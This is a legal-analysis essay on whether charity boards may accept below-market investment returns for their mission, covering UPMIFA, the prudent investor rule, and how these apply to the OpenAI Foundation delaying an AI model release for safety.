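# Whether charities may accept below-market returns for the sake of their mission, and what the law would let the OpenAI Foundation give up for safety

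## The question and the law behind it

The board of an American charity must manage the charity's money prudently and pursue its purpose. Usually the same decision meets both duties, because a charity with more money can do more good. The duties conflict when an investment that would advance the purpose pays less than an ordinary one, or when an asset earns good returns by doing the kind of harm the charity exists to prevent. Lawyers and charity boards have argued since the 1960s about how much return a board may give up in such cases.

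The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company behind ChatGPT and owns about a quarter of it, faces an unusually large version of this problem. Suppose the company has a new AI model ready for sale, and the Foundation's directors conclude that six more months of testing would make the world safer, but expect the delay to drive away customers and lower the value of the Foundation's shares. May they choose the delay? Some delays don't lower the shares' value, and may even raise it, because an accident with a released model would hurt the company too. The legal difficulty arises when the directors expect a loss and want to accept it anyway.

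OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. It added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and reorganized in October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit as well as profit. The Foundation's stake in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation also controls the company. It appoints every member of the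 company's board and can halt the release of a model, according to the *November update* from the campaign Not For Private Gain. As a shareholder, the Foundation gains when the company sells more. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the better the company does, the more the nonprofit's stake will be worth and the more philanthropy it can fund. But because the Foundation also controls the company and has a safety mission, it may have to stop a sale. OpenAI says the structure ensures that mission and commercial success "advance together." That may be true much of the time, but when the two conflict, largely the same people have to decide for both organizations, because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

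### Charities and the duties of their directors

A charity exists for a public purpose and has no owners. The *Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act* (UPMIFA, 2006) defines charitable purposes to include relieving poverty, advancing education or religion, promoting health, and any other purpose that benefits the community. UPMIFA is a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL), a body of state-appointed lawyers who draft statutes for legislatures to adopt. A charity may earn a large surplus but may not pay it out as dividends. To qualify for federal tax exemption, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities*, a charity must commit its assets to exempt purposes in case it dissolves, and its work must generally benefit a large and indefinite class of people.

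Because a charity has no owners, the state attorney general enforces its directors' duties on the public's behalf. Shareholders who dislike what a company's directors do can vote them out, sue or sell their shares, but the people a charity serves usually have none of those options.

Directors owe a duty of care, which requires them to decide in good faith, on adequate information, as a prudent person would. They also owe a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act for the charity and its purpose and not for their own gain or anyone else's. California's statute combines the two. It requires a director to act in good faith, in a manner the director believes to be in the corporation's best interests, and with the care, "including reasonable inquiry," of an ordinarily prudent person in a like position (quoted in a summary of the state's law by Independent Sector, 2016, a national association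 of charities). Lorman (2018), a legal-training publisher, adds a duty of obedience, which requires directors to keep to the charity's purposes and see that it pursues its mission. This is mostly a difference in labels, because the duty of loyalty already covers acting for the charity's purpose.

The duty of care concerns how directors decide more than how their decisions turn out. Under the business judgment rule, courts generally leave honest and informed business decisions alone. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Charities* predicts that the rule will protect charity directors who choose investments in good faith after reasonable inquiry. So a board that carefully studies a lower-return investment before buying it probably meets its duty of care.

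Loyalty is harder to apply. In an ordinary business corporation, "best interests" means something close to value for the shareholders. A charity has no shareholders, so its best interests could mean the size of its funds or the progress of its purpose, and California's statute fits either reading. The rules on charitable investment come from trust law, which had the same ambiguity. Leslie Cornell, general counsel of a nonprofit that advises on investing for social benefit, points out that the old standards stressed loyalty to beneficiaries but left it unclear who a charity's beneficiary was. In *Beyond PRIs*, Cornell (2026) traces much of today's caution among charity boards to legal uncertainty about whether they may sacrifice return. The uncertainty is understandable, since accepting a lower return leaves a charity less to spend on its purpose later, but insisting on the full return may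 mean holding assets that set the purpose back.

### State investment law and federal tax law

General duties leave a lot open, and legislatures have added more specific rules on investment. These start from the prudent investor rule, which comes from private trust law. Under that rule, a fiduciary, meaning anyone who manages property for someone else's benefit, is judged by care, diversification, and the risk and return of the whole portfolio rather than of each holding alone. The Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act (UPMIFA) applies a version of the rule to charities, on the view that the standard should be the same whether a charity is a trust or a nonprofit corporation. Every state except Pennsylvania has enacted the Act in some form.

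Section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code exempts charities from federal income tax, and every charity that qualifies is either a public charity or a private foundation. According to the IRS, a public charity typically raises money from many sources or does its work directly, as hospitals, schools and churches do. A private foundation, such as the Ford Foundation, typically has one major source of money, often a family or company, and mainly makes grants to others.

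Congress sharply separated private foundations from public charities in the Tax Reform Act of 1969, after years of public suspicion that rich donors were using foundations for their own ends. The worry was that a foundation living on one family's fortune lacks the accountability that comes from having to keep asking the public for money. The IRS's *EO operational requirements* gives the same reason for the special restrictions on private foundations. Cornell reports that scholars describe the 1969 reforms as a "grand bargain" in which foundations accepted strict rules in exchange for keeping their tax advantages and their right to exist forever.

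According to the IRS's *Private foundations*, those rules restrict dealings between a foundation and its major donors or other insiders, require it to distribute money for charity each year, and limit both its holdings in private businesses and what it can spend money on. Another rule, section 4944 of the Code, taxes jeopardizing investments, which the foundation's managers make without ordinary business care for its financial needs. It is the federal rule that bears most directly on low returns, and it applies only to private foundations.

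The word "foundation" in a charity's name doesn't determine whether it is a private foundation or a public charity. The IRS presumes that a new charity is a private foundation unless the charity shows otherwise, but the Times report says the OpenAI Foundation is not one. If so, Section 4944 would not bind its directors. Lawyers still base arguments on that section in disputes about both kinds of charity, partly because the IRS has described its own standard as consistent with state investment law.

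### Below-market returns, grants and cheap sales

A below-market return is an expected return lower than the charity could get elsewhere at the same risk. Suppose a charity could invest $1 million in bonds that it expects to pay 7 percent a year, but instead lends the money to a rural clinic, at the same risk, for 4 percent. It gives up three percentage points, or $30,000 in the first year. With all earnings reinvested at those rates, the charity would have about $487,000 less after ten years than if it had bought the bonds.

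The definition depends on the risk and on what the board expects when it invests. A charity that buys ordinary shares and then loses half its money in a crash has given up nothing in this sense. Treasury bills pay less than shares over time, but buying them is not a sacrifice, because the buyer gets safety in exchange. A loan to the clinic at 7 percent, however, would be below market if the clinic were close to bankruptcy and other lenders would ask for 12 percent. The IRS used a similar idea in Notice 2015-62, reprinted in Tax Notes' *IRS Issues Guidance on Investments Made for Charitable Purposes* (2015). The notice discusses an investment that serves a foundation's purposes but has a lower expected return than an unrelated investment might bring. It does not hold risk equal when comparing the two, so it covers some investments that would not count as below market under the stricter definition.

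People often confuse investing for a lower return with making grants or selling an asset for less than it is worth. All three leave the charity poorer than it might have been, but they raise quite different legal questions.

When the charity lends the clinic $1 million at 4 percent, it still owns a promise of repayment with interest. If the loan is part of its investment portfolio, the prudent investor rule governs the board's decision to make it. If the charity gave the clinic the money outright, it would expect nothing back, so the grant would not be judged by its financial return. The same is true of the roughly $41 million that the OpenAI Foundation gave to more than 200 organizations in 2025, according to figures quoted by Slashdot. For a grant, the board considers whether it serves the charity's purpose and, if the money comes from an endowment, whether the charity is spending too fast.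 UPMIFA covers investing and spending from endowments in separate sections.

A board that wants to treat part of its investment portfolio as grant money has to explain why the investment rules don't apply to that part. On Cornell's account, those rules exist to make sure the money is there when the charity needs to spend it, and a board that has set money aside to invest is counting on it to pay for future work. The board's freedom to give away $1 million therefore doesn't by itself show that it may lend that sum at 4 percent, even though the loan would cost far less. The comparison with grants still has some merit, and Cornell relies on a related thought when she compares certain charitable investments to grants in investment form.

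When a charity sells an asset below market value, it matters who the buyer is. If the charity sells a $1 million building for $700,000, the buyer immediately gains $300,000. If the buyer is another charity with the same purpose, the sale may amount to a $300,000 grant, and perhaps a sensible one. If the buyer is a company that belongs to one of the charity's directors, the charity has enriched an insider. The California Attorney General's guide lists the diversion of charitable assets to private individuals as an example of impermissible conduct. A low-interest loan can raise the same concern in a milder form, since the borrower pays less interest than it would at the market rate. This isn't a problem when the borrower is the kind of clinic the charity exists to help.

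Delaying an AI model doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. The Foundation would keep its shares, without buying, selling or giving anything away, and use its control of the company in a way that made them worth less. The effect on its wealth would resemble that of accepting a below-market return, but it would come from the directors' decision about a product. The amounts are also much larger. A 1 percent fall in the value of the holding would cost the Foundation about $1.7 billion, some forty times what it gave in grants in 2025. The company's other shareholders would also lose money, and some of the gain might go to competitors.

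### Three views of what a board may give up

On the strictest view, a board should seek the full market return for the risk it takes and use the proceeds for the charity's purpose. John McCloy of the Ford Foundation held roughly this view in the years before the 1969 Act, when a colleague suggested using the investment portfolio for social purposes. Cornell quotes the colleague's recollection that McCloy called it a nice idea that would not survive the prudent investor rule.

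A more permissive view is that a board may weigh the charity's purpose against return and knowingly accept less money from an investment that itself advances that purpose, as long as it takes proper care over the charity's financial needs. The IRS took this view of private foundations in the 2015 notice.

The remaining view is that the rules on investment return do not apply to assets a charity owns primarily to carry out its purpose. In an example from the official comments on UPMIFA, a university that buys land next to its campus for a dormitory need not show that the land was a good investment in commercial real estate.

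## The view that a charity should seek the full market return

Defenders of the strict view treat earning money and spending it as separate jobs. A board that tries to do both with one investment will probably do at least one of them badly, since the best investment open to a health charity is unlikely also to be its best way to improve people's health.

Suppose a health charity lends $10 million to a group of rural clinics at 4 percent when it could earn 7 percent elsewhere at the same risk. The loan costs the charity $300,000 a year in lost income. If it invested at 7 percent instead, it could give the clinics $300,000 every year and be just as rich. So the loan makes sense only if it does more good than an annual grant of $300,000.

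That is harder than it sounds, because the grant needn't go to those clinics. A board with $300,000 in cash can give it to them, give it to better clinics or spend it on vaccines, and can change its mind next year, while a loan commits the same sum to one set of clinics until they repay. If the clinics could have borrowed elsewhere at 7 percent, the below-market loan saves them $300,000 in interest, so at best it does as much good as the grant.

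A grant also appears in the charity's accounts, so donors and the attorney general can see it and ask what it achieved. Nobody records the interest a charity chose not to earn, and a board can therefore give away a good deal of money through low returns without ever deciding that the cause deserved it.

Someone who cares only about rural clinics can accept every step of this argument. It allows a low-return investment if the investment is worth the return the charity gives up, though people who hold the strict view expect that few will be.

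### How portfolio theory changed the law of trusts

The prudent investor rule goes back to *Harvard College v. Amory* (1830), in which a Massachusetts court told trustees to observe how prudent men manage their own affairs, to consider probable income and the safety of the capital, and to avoid speculation. The American Bankers Association put that language into a model statute in 1942. The American Law Institute, a group of lawyers and judges that publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, used it in its 1959 Restatement of trust law. The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Reform the Standard of Fiduciary Prudence* (1995), a bill to adopt the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, includes the act's official comments, which give this history.

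Under the old "prudent man rule," each investment had to be prudent by itself. Trust law barred whole classes of assets, such as second mortgages and new ventures, and some states published lists of approved investments. John McCloy had this law in mind when he turned down social investing at the Ford Foundation. In the recollection that Cornell quotes, he objected only on legal grounds, and the foundation accepted the idea in 1968.

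Federal officials worried about foundations' investments in the same years, but for a different reason. In a 1965 report to Congress, the Treasury Department complained that some foundations were speculating with charitable money and recommended that Congress stop it. A speculator takes too much risk in the hope of a high return, which is nearly the opposite of what a foundation does when it lends cheaply to a sound clinic. The Treasury's concern therefore supports one part of the strict view, that boards should look after charitable capital, but gives little support to the claim that they must always take the highest return on offer.

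That demand comes more from financial economics. Langbein and Posner (1980) explain the theory in *Social Investing and the Law of Trusts* with a $10 share that has an even chance of being worth $12 or $14 in a year. The expected gain is $3. A $10 share with a 99 percent chance of becoming worthless and a 1 percent chance of reaching $1,300 has the same expected gain, but most people would much rather own the safer one. Investors will therefore pay less for a riskier share, so its buyers can expect a higher return.

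An investor can remove some risk, however, by owning several investments. Langbein and Posner imagine a company that sells dental drills and another that sells fluoride. If one company does well exactly when the other does badly, an investor with equal amounts of both earns a steady return. The comments to the uniform act give the real example of the 1973 oil embargo, when shares in international oil companies fell while domestic oil producers and coal companies gained. Investors can expect a higher return for bearing risks they can't avoid, but not for risks they could have removed by owning more companies.

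Lawyers concluded from this that an asset's risk depends on what else the trust owns, so a court that examines assets one at a time will misjudge it. They also concluded that a trustee who tries to pick winning stocks mostly adds expense, since share prices already reflect most of what the public knows. *The Revolution in Trust Investment Law* (Posner and Langbein, 1976) urged courts to approve "market funds," the forerunners of today's index funds, and warned that trustees who kept to the old methods might later have to pay for the difference.

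The American Law Institute rewrote the rule in 1992 in its Restatement (Third) of Trusts, naming it the prudent investor rule, and the Uniform Prudent Investor Act followed in 1994. Besides the whole-portfolio test, the Act provides that no type of investment is imprudent in itself. It requires trustees to diversify unless, because of special circumstances, the trust's purposes are better served without diversifying. When NCCUSL approved UPMIFA in 2006, it noted that 43 jurisdictions had enacted the 1994 Act.

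Portfolio theory describes every asset by its expected return and its effect on the risk of the whole portfolio. The health of a clinic's patients counts only if it changes one of those numbers, so under the theory a trustee who accepts 4 percent when 7 percent was available at the same risk has made a mistake. The drafters of the 1994 Act took a similar position in their comment on the duty of loyalty. They wrote that no form of "social investing" satisfies that duty if the trustee sacrifices the beneficiaries' interests to help somebody else, and they gave accepting below-market returns as an example. The first authority they cited was Langbein and Posner.

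But the theory explains how to get the most money for a given risk, not whether money is all the investor should want. In a private trust, the law can usually assume an answer. The comments describe a trust that supports an elderly widow of modest means, who presumably wants a safe income rather than investments that reflect the trustee's views on rural health. A charity has no such beneficiary, so the law can't make the same assumption. Even for private trusts, the drafters told trustees to consider an asset's "special relationship or special value" to the purposes of the trust, so the rule was always somewhat broader than the theory behind it.

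### The scholars' case, and what they concede to charities

Langbein and Posner, then law professors at the University of Chicago, wrote about pension funds and university endowments under pressure to sell shares in companies that did business in South Africa, or to invest in union members' neighborhoods. They used "social investing" to mean avoiding otherwise attractive companies and buying otherwise unattractive ones because of the companies' conduct.

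Langbein and Posner thought the drawbacks of a portfolio of virtuous companies were higher expenses and weaker diversification. They did not think its shares would earn less on average, because the share price of a company with poor prospects falls until a buyer can expect the usual return for the risk. To try to measure the loss of diversification, they used a research group's list of 99 companies that a responsible investor should avoid, based on their records on unions, workplace safety, equal employment and South Africa. They asked staff at a Chicago bank to build the best portfolio they could without those companies. The resulting portfolio held 163 stocks, and its return would differ from the market's by more than 4.2 percentage points in about one year in twenty. Langbein and Posner called this a substantial increase in risk.

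That cost is fairly modest, though, and comes from choosing among publicly traded shares. With the loan to the clinics, the charity does expect to earn less, because the loan's price has not been marked down in a market to make up for the low interest. The economic case for the strict view is therefore stronger against the loan than against the portfolios that Langbein and Posner criticized.

Langbein and Posner concluded that trustees of private trusts and pensions may not give up the beneficiaries' money for any other object, whoever gains from it. A charity has no individual beneficiaries to whom the trustee owes the money, so they had to look for other obstacles to social investing by charities, and they found several. A university's charter limits it to education and related purposes, so trustees who use the endowment to express disapproval of a foreign government are doing indirectly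 what they may not do directly. Some causes are political and don't count as charitable at all. Donors or their heirs might sue to recover gifts that the university has diverted. Langbein and Posner also doubted that charity boards deserve as much latitude as business directors, because boards that choose their own successors face less competition. Even so, they were "not prepared to say" that the law forbids social investing by charities, though they advised trustees to resist it where they could.

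Langbein (1985) took a harder line in *Social Investing of Pension Funds and University Endowments*, subtitled "Unprincipled, Futile, and Illegal." But the charter objection from 1980 applies only to investing for causes outside the charity's purpose, so it does not apply to a health charity that lends to clinics.

Forty years later, Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2020) gave the strict view its most careful modern defense, in *Reconciling Fiduciary Duty and Social Conscience*. They distinguish investors who use environmental, social and governance factors to improve their returns from investors who use them to help third parties. A trustee of a pension or private trust may use these factors only if the trustee reasonably expects a better return for the risk and has no other motive. They also argue that avoiding bad companies to raise their cost of capital is self-defeating. If the strategy works,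 those companies must offer investors a higher return, and the investors who stay away will miss it. In a large market it probably won't work, since other investors will buy the shares.

Schanzenbach and Sitkoff make a large exception for charities. A trustee ordinarily must act solely in the beneficiaries' interest, but the trustee of a charity must act solely to further its purpose, and so may pursue an investment's benefits if they fall within that purpose. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff accept such an investment as a substitute for spending money on the purpose directly. On that ground, an environmental charity like the Sierra Club could sell its shares in oil companies. They rely on a comment in the Restatement (Third), which allows charitable trustees to take social considerations into account to the extent that the charity's purposes would justify spending trust funds on the same cause.

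This makes the comparison with a grant part of the legal test. On this account, if the health charity could properly spend $300,000 a year on the clinics, it may give up $300,000 a year in interest to help them, provided the board has acted with ordinary prudence. So the best modern defenders of the strict view no longer rule out all below-market investments, at least when the investments serve the charity's own purpose, but they still count the lost return as a cost.

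### How much return investors give up

The best evidence on how much return mission investors give up comes from venture capital. In *Impact investing*, Barber, Morse and Yasuda (2021) studied 4,659 venture and growth funds that raised money between 1995 and 2014. They classed 159 as impact funds, including a fund only if it stated both a financial and a social goal. The impact funds returned 4.7 percentage points a year less than the others, after controls for industry, starting year, geography and a fund's place in its manager's series.

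Investors who earned a low return may have expected a higher one, so the return alone doesn't show what they were willing to give up. To find that out, Barber and colleagues looked at about 24,000 investments by some 3,500 investors and compared the funds each investor chose with the others raising money in the same year. They estimated each fund's expected return from information available at the time, then measured how much a higher expected return and an impact goal each raised the chance that someone would invest. If an impact goal raises that chance as much as three extra percentage points of expected return would, investors are treating the goal as worth three points. The estimates ranged from 2.5 to 3.7 points, or roughly $250,000 to $370,000 a year on a $10 million holding. The clinic loan, which gives up three points, is therefore about typical.

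Development organizations and foundations, grouped together as investors with a mission, accepted returns 3.4 to 6.2 points lower. Foundations alone were willing to give up only a little, and only in some versions of the analysis. Investors who face legal limits on pursuing nonfinancial goals (the researchers include the federal pension statute and UPMIFA) were willing to give up less than others. That fits Cornell's account of boards that hold back because they are unsure what the law allows.

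The exact figures call for some caution. The expected returns are the researchers' estimates, and errors in them tend to make the sacrifice look larger than it was, although Barber and colleagues corrected for this statistically. Not all funds report their results. The controls behind the 4.7-point gap also don't measure risk directly, so if impact funds are less risky, part of the gap reflects that lower risk and isn't a sacrifice for the mission.

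Other research supports this finding. In a 2015 study summarized by Barber and colleagues, Kovner and Lerner found that 28 American venture funds for community development invested earlier, in less usual industries, and had fewer successful exits. *Impact Investing and Venture Capital Industry Experimental Evidence*, a later conference paper, cites both studies against the popular claim that impact ventures do well financially by doing good, and argues that this claim often rests on anecdotes. However, research reviewed by Barber and colleagues shows that socially responsible mutual funds, which buy publicly traded shares, have performed about as well as other mutual funds. Langbein and Posner predicted this result in 1980.

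So investors in private markets do knowingly accept lower returns. These studies don't measure how much good the money did, so they can't show whether a charity that gave up three percentage points of return got good value or wasted its money.

### What a grant cannot buy

The comparison with a grant assumes the charity could use cash to achieve whatever the investment would have, and sometimes it can't. Cornell points out that commercial money flows to places and industries that can pay competitive returns, which leaves out many early-stage social enterprises, job-training programs and services for poor communities. If the clinics need $10 million for new buildings and no bank will lend it, a $300,000 grant won't pay for them. A charity that agrees to absorb the first losses may also persuade commercial lenders to join in. When the clinics repay the loan, the charity can lend the money again.

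Defenders of the strict view have a good answer to part of this. If banks won't lend to the clinics at 7 percent, then 7 percent isn't the market rate for that risk. If the banks would want, say, 12 percent, the charity is giving up eight points, or $800,000 a year. It could instead grant the clinics that money to help pay a bank's interest, and they would still get their buildings.

The answer fails when no bank would lend to the clinics at any rate, perhaps because they are too small to be worth investigating. There is then no bank loan to subsidize, so a grant of a few hundred thousand dollars a year could not replace the charity's loan. The charity can still ask whether the loan is a good use of its money, but the difference between 4 and 7 percent no longer settles the question.

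Control of a company is even harder to replace with cash. A charity that sells a controlling stake at the full price loses the power to decide what the company does, and the new owner may refuse to sell the stake back. Without its control of OpenAI, the OpenAI Foundation could pay for safety research at every university in the country and still have no right to stop the company from releasing a model. If its mission requires stopping a dangerous release, a larger grants budget is a poor substitute for control.

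Using control in this way costs money, possibly more than ordinary social investing does. Langbein and Posner left shareholder voting out of their main argument, but they noted in a footnote that voting that succeeds in turning a company away from profit costs more than choosing different shares. An investor who avoids one company can buy shares in another at a fair price, while an investor who makes a company less profitable takes a loss on shares it already owns. The strict view is right that the board should count that loss, but it depends on the mistaken assumption that the money saved could always buy the same result.

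Some lawyers also reject the strict view of a charity director's duties. The law firm Reinhart (2025) argues that the duty of obedience obliges charities to consider their purposes when they invest, and complains that courts and policymakers overlook the difference between charities and other investors. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Fiduciary Duties and ESG Investing* (2015) responds directly to the 1994 comment, arguing that a charity that invests in its mission satisfies the duty of loyalty even if another investment would have paid more. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff reach nearly the same conclusion, though they are on the other side of the debate, which suggests that the disagreement about charities is narrower than the rhetoric of the 1980s implied.

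### Where the view still binds

The strict view is still the law, or close to it, for pensions and for private trusts whose terms don't set a different rule. It also applies to most of what an ordinary charity owns. A hospital's government bonds and index funds help its patients only by earning money, so its board has no mission-based reason to accept a lower return on them.

The view also limits what a charity may do for good causes that aren't its own. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff discuss a university whose purposes arguably don't include fighting climate change. If the university is a corporation, as most charities are, its board may sell its oil shares partly to fight climate change, but only if it reasonably concludes that the sale won't materially weaken the portfolio. Under the stricter rule for charitable trusts, having that motive would itself be a breach.

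The directors of the OpenAI Foundation are in a better position than that university, because making AI safer falls within the Foundation's purpose. But if they treat the stake in OpenAI as an ordinary investment, the prudent investor rule creates a problem even apart from safety. Nearly all of the Foundation's wealth is in one company, and the rule generally requires trustees to diversify. A board that applied it strictly would consider selling shares. The drafters of the 1994 Act allowed for exceptions, such as a family's wish to keep its business, so the Foundation may have good reason to keep its shares. Its best reason is probably that the shares are tied to its control of OpenAI and so to its mission. Anyone who cites the rule against a costly safety delay has to explain why the same rule lets the Foundation keep the shares, and it is hard to do that without relying on the mission that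 would also justify the delay.

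## The view that a board may weigh purpose against return

UPMIFA, the model state law on how charities invest, requires a charity's board to consider the charity's purposes whenever it invests. A prudent board must consider both an asset's expected return and its connection to those purposes. John Langbein served on the committee that drafted the law, but the text NCCUSL approved in 2006 is more permissive than his early writing, including a 1985 article that called social investing by university endowments illegal.

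On this view, the health charity doesn't need an exception from the investment rules to lend to rural clinics at 4 percent instead of earning 7. The loan is an investment, and the board wants to earn money on it. The board weighs the three percentage points of lost return against the help to the clinics and decides whether to lend.

A mission-related investment, as Cornell explains, seeks a financial return, often close to the market rate, and also serves the charity's mission. Lawyers use the term, but it appears in no statute. The money comes from the investment portfolio, not the grant budget. Foundation lawyers sometimes call that portfolio "the other 95 percent" because a private foundation must distribute about 5 percent of its assets for charity each year.

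### What UPMIFA requires of a board

Section 3 of UPMIFA begins with the rule that a charity "shall consider" its own charitable purposes and those of the fund it is investing, unless a donor has given other written instructions. These purposes can differ, as when a hospital's purpose is to promote health in general but one of its funds exists only to train nurses.

The duty to "consider" a charity's mission is easy to meet. A board that discusses rural health for an hour and then buys an index fund has met it. The duty is more useful to a board as a defense, because critics can hardly fault directors for considering their mission when the law requires it.

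UPMIFA then applies the duty of care of an ordinarily prudent person "in a like position." This wording comes from a model statute for nonprofit corporations, and the model statute for business corporations uses much the same wording. But UPMIFA's comments explain that a prudent person in this position knows the institution is a charity and decides accordingly. A prudent director of a health charity might therefore have reason to lend to the clinics at 4 percent, even though a prudent mutual fund manager would have none.

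The board must also keep its costs reasonable and make a reasonable effort to verify the relevant facts. If it accepts a lower return because the clinics treat patients who have nowhere else to go, it should presumably check whether those patients could get care elsewhere.

UPMIFA has no loyalty standard of its own. Its drafters left corporate directors and trustees under their existing rules, which leaves a gap in the permissive view. The comments to the 1994 Uniform Prudent Investor Act gave accepting below-market returns as an example of disloyalty, and the comments on section 3 of UPMIFA neither repeat nor withdraw that warning. If the health charity's directors are accused of disloyalty over the clinic loan, they can't rely on UPMIFA alone. They will need the argument, which Schanzenbach and Sitkoff accept, that people who run a charity owe their loyalty to its purpose.

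### The eight factors

A board must consider eight factors wherever they are relevant:

- general economic conditions
- the possible effect of inflation or deflation
- the tax consequences
- the part each investment plays in the whole portfolio
- the expected total return
- the charity's other resources
- the need to make distributions and to preserve capital
- the asset's "special relationship or special value, if any," to the charitable purposes

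The eighth factor comes from the 1994 Act. It seldom gives the trustee of a private trust a reason to accept less money, but it can give a charity one.

It is harder to say how much the charitable purpose should count, and the best guidance is in the official comments. According to them, some assets have both an investment purpose and a charitable one without being primarily charitable, and a prudent board may take the charitable purpose into account. The weight it gives the eighth factor should depend on how much the charity uses the asset to accomplish its purpose.

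The eighth factor should count for very little when the health charity owns shares in a large drug company, because the company would sell the same drugs to the same people if the charity sold its shares. The factor should count somewhat more for a deposit in a local bank that lends to clinics among other customers. It should count for a lot with the direct loan, since the charity chose the borrowers and set the interest rate to help their patients. If the charity owns and runs a clinic, UPMIFA's investment rules don't apply to the building, because the charity holds it primarily for its charitable work.

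The comment covers keeping an asset as well as buying one, so the eighth factor can also justify keeping an asset that a purely financial investor would sell.

Some people read the factor as a restriction too. Cornell cites a 2021 complaint in which the Climate Defense Project, an advocacy group, argued that Harvard's fossil fuel investments violated it. The group said that Harvard, by helping to finance damage to the climate and to human health, had failed to consider its own commitment to a more just world. The group has a point, because UPMIFA says that boards "must" consider the factor, presumably even when it favors selling, but the law only requires them to consider it. If Harvard's managers weighed the conflict and decided to keep the shares, they complied with this part of the law.

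### A $10 million loan from a $100 million fund

Under UPMIFA, boards must judge each investment as part of the whole portfolio, within a strategy whose "risk and return objectives" suit the charity. Suppose the health charity lends $10 million of a $100 million fund to the clinics at 4 percent and earns 7 percent on the rest. The fund then earns $6.7 million a year instead of $7 million, so a loan that earns three percentage points less than the alternative lowers the fund's overall return by only 0.3 points.

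The portfolio test doesn't make most of the loss disappear, because combining investments can remove part of their risk but not a low expected return. The charity loses $300,000 a year whatever else it owns. The 0.3-point figure shows that the fund can probably afford the loan, but the board still needs a reason to make it.

The board can use most of the other factors to work out what it can afford. Economic conditions and inflation matter because the interest rate is fixed. If inflation rises above 4 percent, the loan will lose purchasing power every year, so a board that fears inflation should lend for a shorter time or at an adjustable rate. Taxes probably make no difference to a simple loan by a charity. The loan's place in the portfolio could even count in its favor if the clinics' ability to repay doesn't depend on the stock market.

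The need to make distributions and preserve capital is probably the most important financial factor. Suppose inflation is 2.5 percent and the charity spends 4 percent of the fund each year. It needs a return of about 6.5 percent to maintain the fund's real value, and with the loan it expects 6.7 percent. If it spends 4.5 percent, it needs about 7 percent, and the loan leaves it 0.3 points short. The board could still make the loan, but it would have to cut spending by $300,000, raise that amount from donors or let the fund slowly shrink in real terms. A charity with large annual donations can absorb the shortfall more easily than one that lives on its endowment, so the board also has to consider the charity's other resources.

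If the board spends nothing from the fund and always keeps a tenth of it in loans like this one, the fund will hold about $191.3 million after ten years instead of $196.7 million. The board has to decide whether a decade of help to the clinics is worth $5.4 million. A prudent board could reasonably decide that it is, because the charity uses the loan so directly to promote health. It couldn't reasonably decide the same about a $10 million drug-company bond with the same shortfall, because the bond would do almost nothing for patients.

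A careless board could misuse the portfolio test by approving ten such loans one at a time. Each would lower the fund's return by only 0.3 points, but together they would use up the whole $100 million and cut the return from 7 percent to 4. Because the test applies to the whole portfolio, the board should add up everything it is giving up. The fund's size also matters, since the same $10 million loan would lower a $20 million fund's return by 1.5 points. The OpenAI Foundation, if these rules apply to it at all, has few other assets to offset a loss on its one large holding.

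### Keeping everything in one asset

UPMIFA requires a charity to diversify unless it reasonably determines that "special circumstances" make an undiversified fund better for the fund's purposes. Suppose a donor gives the health charity a controlling stake in the only company that makes a cheap treatment for a tropical disease. While it keeps the shares, the charity can stop the company from raising the price. If it sells them at a fair price and spreads the money over hundreds of companies, it can expect much the same return with far less risk, so keeping them is a mistake by the standards of portfolio theory. UPMIFA would probably let the board keep them anyway, because the exception depends on the fund's purposes, and a cheap treatment serves those.

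Section 3 doesn't mention accepting a lower return, and this exception is the closest it comes to saying that a board may put purpose ahead of financial results. A charity that holds nearly all its assets in one company takes a large risk for no extra return. If a board may take that risk for the sake of its purpose, it may presumably sometimes accept a somewhat lower return for the same reason.

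The exception has limits. The drafters assumed that prudence normally requires diversification, and they wrote in the comments that the circumstances must be exceptional. The board must base its decision on the charity's needs and not solely on the donor's benefit. It may keep donated shares in the hope of further gifts from the donor, but it must weigh that hope against everything else that affects whether the shares are suitable.

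A board must also decide, within a reasonable time after receiving property, whether to keep or sell it, and then act on that decision. UPMIFA doesn't favor either choice, and its drafters noted that keeping property indefinitely may be prudent. But a board breaks this rule if it still holds a large block of donated shares years later because nobody put the matter on the agenda.

A donor's written terms can change the default rules on diversification and on reviewing gifts. According to the comments, a charity's own governing documents can too. Neither the donor's terms nor the governing documents can remove the duties to act with care, keep costs reasonable and investigate.

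### Delaware, California and other states

State legislatures have mostly kept the model text, with small changes. Kansas's drafting committee, for instance, removed a rule that people with special skills must use them when they invest for a charity. It feared the rule would increase volunteers' liability and discourage them from serving on boards.

Delaware, where the OpenAI Foundation is incorporated, added a sentence to the end of its version of the NCCUSL rules on investment that allows a charity to "take into account social, environmental or governance values," to the extent that "sustainable investment strategies" align with the charity's purposes. The sentence comes from the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 12 of the Delaware Code*, which became law on August 6, 2020, and applies to funds regardless of when they were created.

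Most of that act makes technical changes to trust law, and both houses passed it with no votes against. According to the summary in Plural Policy's *HB 334* (2020), the aim was "to make it clear" that charities may use sustainable strategies that fit their purposes, and to match recent changes to Delaware's trust statutes. So the legislature apparently thought it was confirming a power that charities already had.

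The Delaware sentence probably adds little for a charity that invests in its own mission. It doesn't mention returns, and it covers only "sustainable investment strategies," which the statute doesn't define. The eighth factor covers any special relationship between an asset and the charity's purposes. A Delaware health charity could cite both in support of a clinic loan, but the eighth factor would help it more. The Delaware sentence is most useful against a critic who claims that social values have no place in a prudent portfolio, because a Delaware charity can now reply that the statute mentions them by name.

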